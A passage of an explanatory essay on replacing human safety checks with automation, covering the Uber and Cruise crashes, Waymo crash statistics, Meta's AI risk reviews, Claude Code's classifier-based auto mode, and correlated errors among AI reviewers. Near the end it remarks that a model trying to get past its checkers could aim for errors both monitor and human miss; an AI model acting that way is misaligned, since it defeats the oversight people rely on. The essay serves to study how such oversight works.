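The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She had looked down for nearly a third of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds on that same stretch of road. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

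The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who oversee a reliable machine stop watching it closely. People get worse at catching a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. Airline pilots, who have more training and a colleague beside them, also miss such failures.

Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a bonus for her performance in late 2017. The company also encouraged operators to report one another, but operators working alone had no colleague in the car to report them.

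The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, took away a safeguard, and made Uber's poor oversight more harmful. The tablet reduced the total work in the car, but the remaining operator, who was supposed to watch the road, now had to look away to enter notes.

The NTSB did not claim that a second operator would have prevented the crash, and that person might have been typing just before it happened. But the driver would have been much less likely to stream a show for the whole trip with a colleague beside her. This effect on the driver's behavior probably mattered more than having a second person watch the road. Uber's explanation covered only the note-taking, much as the workload studies of the DC-9-80 had covered only a crew's visible tasks. Before the change, Uber could have counted how often second operators had been the first to notice a hazard,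 but the NTSB's report mentions no such count.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in every car. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also restored Volvo's emergency braking and improved its own software. In a simulation of the crash, the improved software braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

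### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

By October 2023, Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Nobody watched each car continuously from a distance either. On the night of 2 October, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the street.

Cruise (2024) later released two investigations that it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the law firm's clients included GM and that its report was silent on GM's internal discussions. Exponent's timeline, measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, runs as follows:

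- **2.9 seconds before:** A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian, who was crossing against the signal. The impact throws her into the Cruise car's path.
- **0 seconds:** The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, having only just begun to brake, and a front wheel runs over her.
- **1.78 seconds:** The car stops.
- **1.83 seconds:** It moves off again with her underneath.
- **5.8 seconds:** The software detects that the wheels are turning by different amounts, and the car begins to stop.
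- **8.8 seconds:** The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

The car moved off because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Just before impact, the laser sensors it used to locate objects could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. Cruise had designed its cars to make an emergency stop after a serious frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after the kind of side impact the software had recorded. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from registering this.

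Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. A safety driver would have felt the impact and could have held the brake down. The software had some of the same clues. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and a wheel spun as her body resisted the car's movement, but the software did not interpret these clues correctly.

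Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a safety driver might also have prevented the first impact by slowing down as the danger developed. Exponent thought a reasonable driver probably could not have avoided it, because of glare, the windscreen pillar and how unexpected the event was.

The published speeds are consistent with Koopman's view. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was about 75 feet from where it would hit her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 55 feet. But that driver would have had to see the Nissan's collision and immediately brake for something in another lane. The case that a person on board would have prevented the dragging is much stronger.

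### What the remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. The car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, so no remote worker could have intervened in time. The software that had failed to locate the pedestrian also controlled whether the car would wait for human advice, so the same mistake kept it from waiting.

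According to notes from Cruise's own review, one remote worker recalled seeing the pedestrian land on the front of the car and hearing bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either worker, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw. Cruise did not interview the remote staff until 10 October, eight days after the crash. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that the remote staff or anyone else at Cruise had done so.

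Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar crash, as Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The change fixed the known fault at far less cost than putting a person in every car. But a software fix can't replace a safety driver, who is also there to handle faults that nobody has discovered yet.

### California's response

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. The suspension did not affect Cruise's permit to test cars with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could therefore keep testing in the state only if it put safety drivers back in its cars.

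In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) objected to both the car's second movement and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Officials said the video Cruise showed them on 3 October ended at the first stop, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. But more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, and nobody mentioned it to the DMV at that meeting.

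### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles in five US cities with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo compares its number of crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe how the company built such estimates for an earlier study of 56.7 million miles. The estimates were based on state records of crashes and mileage, limited to the places and kinds of road where Waymo operates.

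Waymo's summary adds the figures for all injuries. The company publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

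Although three serious crashes is a small number, chance can't explain the gap between three and the 58 expected. The 95% interval for a count of three runs up to about nine, less than a sixth of the expected number. Deaths alone are too rare to compare. Human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over this distance, at roughly the US average of a little over one per 100 million miles.

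A company that analyses its own safety can choose methods that favour it, as the aircraft manufacturers and unions did with their accident data. Waymo has reduced this risk by publishing its data. Waymo (2025) also explains each change in method and links to earlier versions, so outsiders can check whether a change made its results look better.

The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only those serious enough that a human driver would typically have reported them to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury result is very close to Waymo's own figure.

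The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The comparison required judgement about which crashes a person would have reported. If anything, this probably made Waymo look worse, because people fail to report about half of all crashes, including many that the law requires them to report.

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, some of them in old cars without automatic braking. A sober professional driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But passengers and pedestrians face the real mix of drivers, so the average is a reasonable standard for deciding whether Waymo makes the roads safer.

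### The missing comparison with a safety driver

These studies compare a driverless car with an ordinary human driver, not with the same car under a safety driver's supervision.

A driverless car can be safer than ordinary drivers but less safe than the same car with a safety driver. Suppose ordinary drivers crash once in 500,000 miles, and a driverless car would crash once in 2 million. If a safety driver prevented half of the car's crashes, the supervised car would crash once in 4 million miles. The driverless car would crash a quarter as often as ordinary drivers, but removing the safety driver would have doubled its crash rate.

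Nobody knows what share of crashes safety drivers prevent. The IIHS study included 89 Waymo crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation and 25 with a person supervising. Comparing crash rates would also require the supervised mileage, which federal rules do not make companies report. California has required companies that test with safety drivers to report their mileage annually, but a comparison based on mileage alone would not be fair, because companies often use supervised cars to try out new software and unfamiliar streets.

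Safety drivers can also make things worse. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes one who took over to avoid a head-on collision and crashed into something else. If the expense of paying safety drivers keeps a service small, more people will travel with ordinary human drivers. When a service reduces injuries as much as Waymo's does, keeping it small could easily lead to more deaths than the safety drivers prevent. This is the best argument for using ordinary drivers as the standard, but it applies only to a company that has shown its cars are much safer than those drivers.

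Waymo could not have shown this when it first removed its safety drivers, because the evidence came from driving without them. The company describes the crash data as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide when its cars are ready. Starting with a small service limited the harm a wrong decision could cause.

### Tesla

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each car, usually from the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it began carrying some passengers without a monitor, while other cars in the city still had one. This could have provided a comparison missing from Waymo's record, between similar cars with and without monitors in the same city at the same time.

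Outsiders can't make that comparison without the mileage for each group. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 50 million miles and a terrible one over 100,000. IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo was the only company that volunteered its driverless mileage. Tesla must report its crashes, but it withheld the crash descriptions as confidential in its early reports on the service. As of late 2026, Tesla's crash reports therefore cannot show whether removing the monitors made its service more dangerous.

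### Permits and crash reports

California requires a separate permit for testing cars without a safety driver and another for offering them to the public. The state therefore knows when a company wants to remove the driver, can ask for evidence at that point, and can suspend the permit if the cars perform badly.

Arizona required much less when Uber was testing there. Companies could test with or without a person in the car, and they did not have to apply. An order of 1 March 2018 required companies running empty cars to confirm in writing that they met certain conditions, but the state had no process for checking these statements. IEEE Spectrum reports that Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies. Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves.

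A permit requirement for driverless testing would not have applied when Uber cut its crews from two people to one, because a person was still at the wheel. A company can also reduce its remote staff without any visible change in the car.

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving within 30 seconds of impact. These reports made the IIHS study possible, but they rarely include problems that do not end in a collision, such as delays to emergency vehicles. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A person at the wheel could probably have moved it sooner.

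The reports also depend on companies telling the truth. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). A separate settlement with NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and corrected four more that had left out necessary details about how its software behaved.

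Regulators could fill the largest gap by requiring every company to report its mileage, split by whether anyone was supervising from inside the car or remotely. Companies already need these figures to run their services.

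## Replacing human reviewers of software and company decisions

At technology companies, someone other than the author often has to approve a feature launch or code change. Since 2025, some companies have handed much of this checking to AI. No certificate sets how many reviewers a company needs, so the company can usually remove them by changing its own procedures.

### Meta's product risk reviews

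For years, reviewers at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, checked whether each new feature might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread falsehoods. A product team could not launch an update until the reviewers approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews.

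Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the project's risks and the requirements it must meet. The team then confirms for itself that it has met them. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a review.

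Meta wanted to launch products faster. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the change would "simplify decision-making". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought automation could reduce duplicated work but wanted people to check the systems.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing the results. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. For users in the European Union, decisions would stay with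 Meta's Irish headquarters.

Meta has a good case for automating routine checks. For example, it requires products to delete a user's data within a set time if the user asks. Software can apply hundreds of such rules more consistently than a tired reviewer. The weak point is deciding which projects are routine, because a team that hasn't noticed a risk will leave it out of the questionnaire and see no reason to ask for a human reviewer. Meta's reviewers then depend on the team to notice the risk, much as Cruise's remote staff depended on the car's software to detect that it needed help.

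In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In a memo to staff quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Protti credited automation with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, wrote that "the results are clear" but gave no error rate for the old process or the new one. He also wrote that AI usually does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. If experts double-check every project, Meta has kept its human check. Otherwise, the value of the check depends on how many projects they review and how Meta chooses them.

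Meta could measure how often its AI system misses risks. Meta's *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 reviews a month, so automating 90% would mean about 1,620 automated decisions a month. If experts re-examined 300 of these at random and found no missed risks, Meta could be 95% confident that the system missed risks in less than about 1% of decisions, or 16 a month. Meta would also need the human reviewers' rate for comparison, since they surely missed risks too. One former employee told Allyn and Bond that outsiders regularly found problems in new products that Meta should have taken more seriously, and those products had gone through human review. The best test would have been to have people and the AI system review the same projects separately for a few months before cutting any jobs.

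Meta has since gone further in a separate process, reviewing users' posts. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was already doing half of that work.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

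In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, now checks each action, which the user used to do. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic explained the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had approved 97% of permission requests. Many had also avoided being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

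The argument for removing a reviewer who approves nearly everything is that they stop very little, so removing them loses little and avoids many interruptions.

### What an approval rate cannot show

An approval rate does not show whether a reviewer is any good. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, five of which are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects those five and 25 that are harmless but unwanted, approving 97%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 at random has the same approval rate but will most likely miss all five dangerous commands.

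Airline first officers would also have a high approval rate if anyone counted it, because captains are usually right. Reviewers should be judged by how many of the rare errors they catch, which can be measured only if someone knows where the errors are. For example, a tester can slip known errors into the ordinary work, without telling the reviewers which items they are, and count how many the reviewers reject.

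Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because the computer never ran it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two overlapped:

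| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If Anthropic had kept the human check and added the classifier, people would have caught six commands that the classifier missed, or about one in 175. The Stockholm screening study found a similar figure for a second radiologist.

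Tiredness explains only part of the testers' poor result, since they caught only about 17% even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Permission requests may be a bad way to use a person. When Claude presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but they suggest that people do read plans, perhaps because a plan covers something they have an opinion on.

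The experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake might check commands more carefully. A classifier may also do better on "clearly dangerous" commands than on subtle ones, which a person who knows the project might recognise. A full comparison would also count the safe commands each checker blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic sells the product, although an outside company recruited the testers and recorded their choices.

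Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, partly because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, the overall rate of such harm would have been slightly higher in auto mode. A model also graded the harm, and it may have missed the same things as the classifier.

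Even so, the planted commands are good evidence that most people add very little by approving individual commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That is sensible, but the experiment gives little reason to expect good reviews from people clicking through the same requests.

Tests with planted errors also don't measure the benefit of a reviewer's effect on the people under review. Uber's operator would probably not have watched television with a colleague beside her. A Meta product team may drop a risky idea because it knows a reviewer will ask about it, and that idea never appears in any count of rejections. A test could detect this effect only by comparing what teams propose with and without a reviewer.

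### Reviewing changes to software

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared project as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the project accepts it. AI now writes and reviews many pull requests. On one kind of file, human reviewers still notice many things that AI reviewers miss.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. One bad line can affect everything the agent does there, and no automatic test can tell whether an instruction is true or necessary. Yet 71.9% of the changes received no substantive review from anyone. In 148 cases, one AI system wrote the change and another was the only reviewer.

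The researchers then collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised and that other people had checked. They gave three AI reviewers the same changes, along with the full project, and asked two people to judge whether the AI reviews raised the same concerns. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human reviewers' concerns. They tended to comment on structure and missed factual errors, outdated instructions and unnecessary rules.

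The 4% figure covers only problems that people had noticed, so an AI reviewer got no credit for finding a real problem that people had overlooked. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released newer models than the ones tested by the time the study appeared. Even so, the result shows that the two kinds of reviewer were looking at different things, and a project that dropped its human reviewers would have lost nearly all of the concerns they raised.

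The contrast with Anthropic's experiment makes sense because a command that deletes a database looks dangerous to any careful reader, and a classifier reads every command carefully. Whether a project still needs a particular rule depends on its history and its maintainers' plans, which may not be written down, but the human reviewer has another source of information, as the navigator did.

AI reviewers can also notice a defect and still accept the code. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes known to be wrong. Anthropic's Haiku model, on its high-effort setting, accepted 28 of them, and it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. Similarly, the engineer on United 173 warned about fuel, but the warning did not change what the captain did. The remedy may be easier for software, because a company can require a person to check any change in which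 the AI reviewer describes a defect, even if the reviewer accepts it.

### Did Amazon bring back senior sign-off?

In early 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon had tightened human review after AI tools contributed to outages. The reports concern two separate episodes, and Amazon disputes much of the reporting on both.

The first was a disruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. According to Tech Brew (2026), the Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, for a 13-hour outage that began when it deleted and recreated part of its environment. Futurism reported that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval, as they usually would. Amazon replied, according to GeekWire, that someone had set the access permissions wrongly, which could have happened with any tool. It also said that only one service was affected.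 But according to The Stack, Amazon told the Financial Times that it had since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems.

In March 2026, after a series of problems with Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times obtained an internal email and a briefing. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* says that junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need senior sign-off. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. However, Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen an earlier version of the briefing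 that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was deleted before the meeting.

Amazon has confirmed the extra peer review at AWS, but the claim that Amazon restored senior sign-off is unproven. We can't tell from either episode how many faulty changes a human reviewer would have stopped. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date, or might have relied on it too.

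### Shared failure

A company that wants two checks but finds people slow and expensive can have one AI model check another. This works less well when the models are prone to shared failure, meaning that both miss an error because they have the same weakness. Similarly, three inertial navigation units given the same wrong starting position would have agreed with one another.

Suppose one checker misses a share *p* of errors and another misses a share *q*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share *pq*. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share is higher:

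both miss = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The formula assumes the company acts whenever either checker objects.

Suppose two models each miss 10% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Together they miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% of errors. If one model is replaced with a person who misses 20% of errors, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the remaining model's, the pair misses 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.2%. The person is the better partner despite being twice as likely as the second model to miss an error, and would remain so until they missed about 40% of errors.

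Real figures can reverse this result. In Anthropic's experiment the correlation between the testers and the classifier was only about 0.09, but the testers missed so much that it hardly mattered:

| Pair of checkers | Miss rates | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models (illustrative) | 10% and 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Model and person (illustrative) | 10% and 20% | 0.1 | 3.2% |
| Anthropic's classifier and a tester | 11% and 86% | 0.09 | 10.4% |
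| Anthropic's classifier and an equally good second model (hypothetical) | 11% and 11% | 0.56 | 6.7% |

A second model would probably be a better backup for checking commands than a typical user, even if the two models shared many weaknesses. A person who makes different mistakes from the model is useful only if they also catch a reasonable share of its errors.

The correlation of 0.56 in the last row comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies made little difference. The correlation could well be higher or lower for dangerous commands than for this task.

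Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges built from five smaller, openly available models. The average correlation between these judges was 0.21. To estimate how many independent judges a panel was equivalent to, the researchers divided the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where *r* is the average correlation. The ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models to only about 1.4. The correlation between leading and small models was just 0.07. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones (the original three and three from Google) raised the accuracy of the panel's majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the original three alone reached 93.3%.

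*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with different measures. It compared answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models may keep making the same mistakes as each other as they improve, although they also make fewer mistakes overall. A model used to grade others gave weaker models too much credit, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

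Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting did not always select the correct answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes 67 models that all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as the paper's statistical model predicted from the correlation between pairs of models. Calculations based on pairs can therefore make a large group of models look safer than it is.

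*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment that shows such a gap in software. Four AI models each reviewed code with planted bugs five times. One bug broke a rule of medical record-keeping: a code for the cause of an injury, such as a fall, cannot be the patient's main diagnosis. All four models missed it every time, though a hospital billing clerk might have caught it at once.

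Human reviewers also make some of the same mistakes as the model, especially if they see its verdict first, as radiologists did when shown wrong suggestions. Anthropic's testers did not see the classifier's decision, which helped keep the correlation low. If a company shows reviewers the model's approval before they look, their judgments could become much less independent. Reviewers may also lose skill if they do less of the work themselves. The formula describes unintentional mistakes, so a model trying to get past its checkers could do more damage by aiming for whatever both of them miss.

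### The European rule on human oversight

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems, though probably not of Meta's product reviews or most coding agents. *Article 14* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Among other things, overseers must be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and stop it safely, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

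The law goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. But there is a large exception, which covers some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if European or national law considers it disproportionate.

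These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and a trained person beside it. Claude Code's permission requests would have done well on such a checklist because users could refuse any command, but the testers approved 86% of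 the dangerous ones. Regulators could use the delay to decide which high-risk systems need a test with planted errors, and how many of those errors an overseer must catch.
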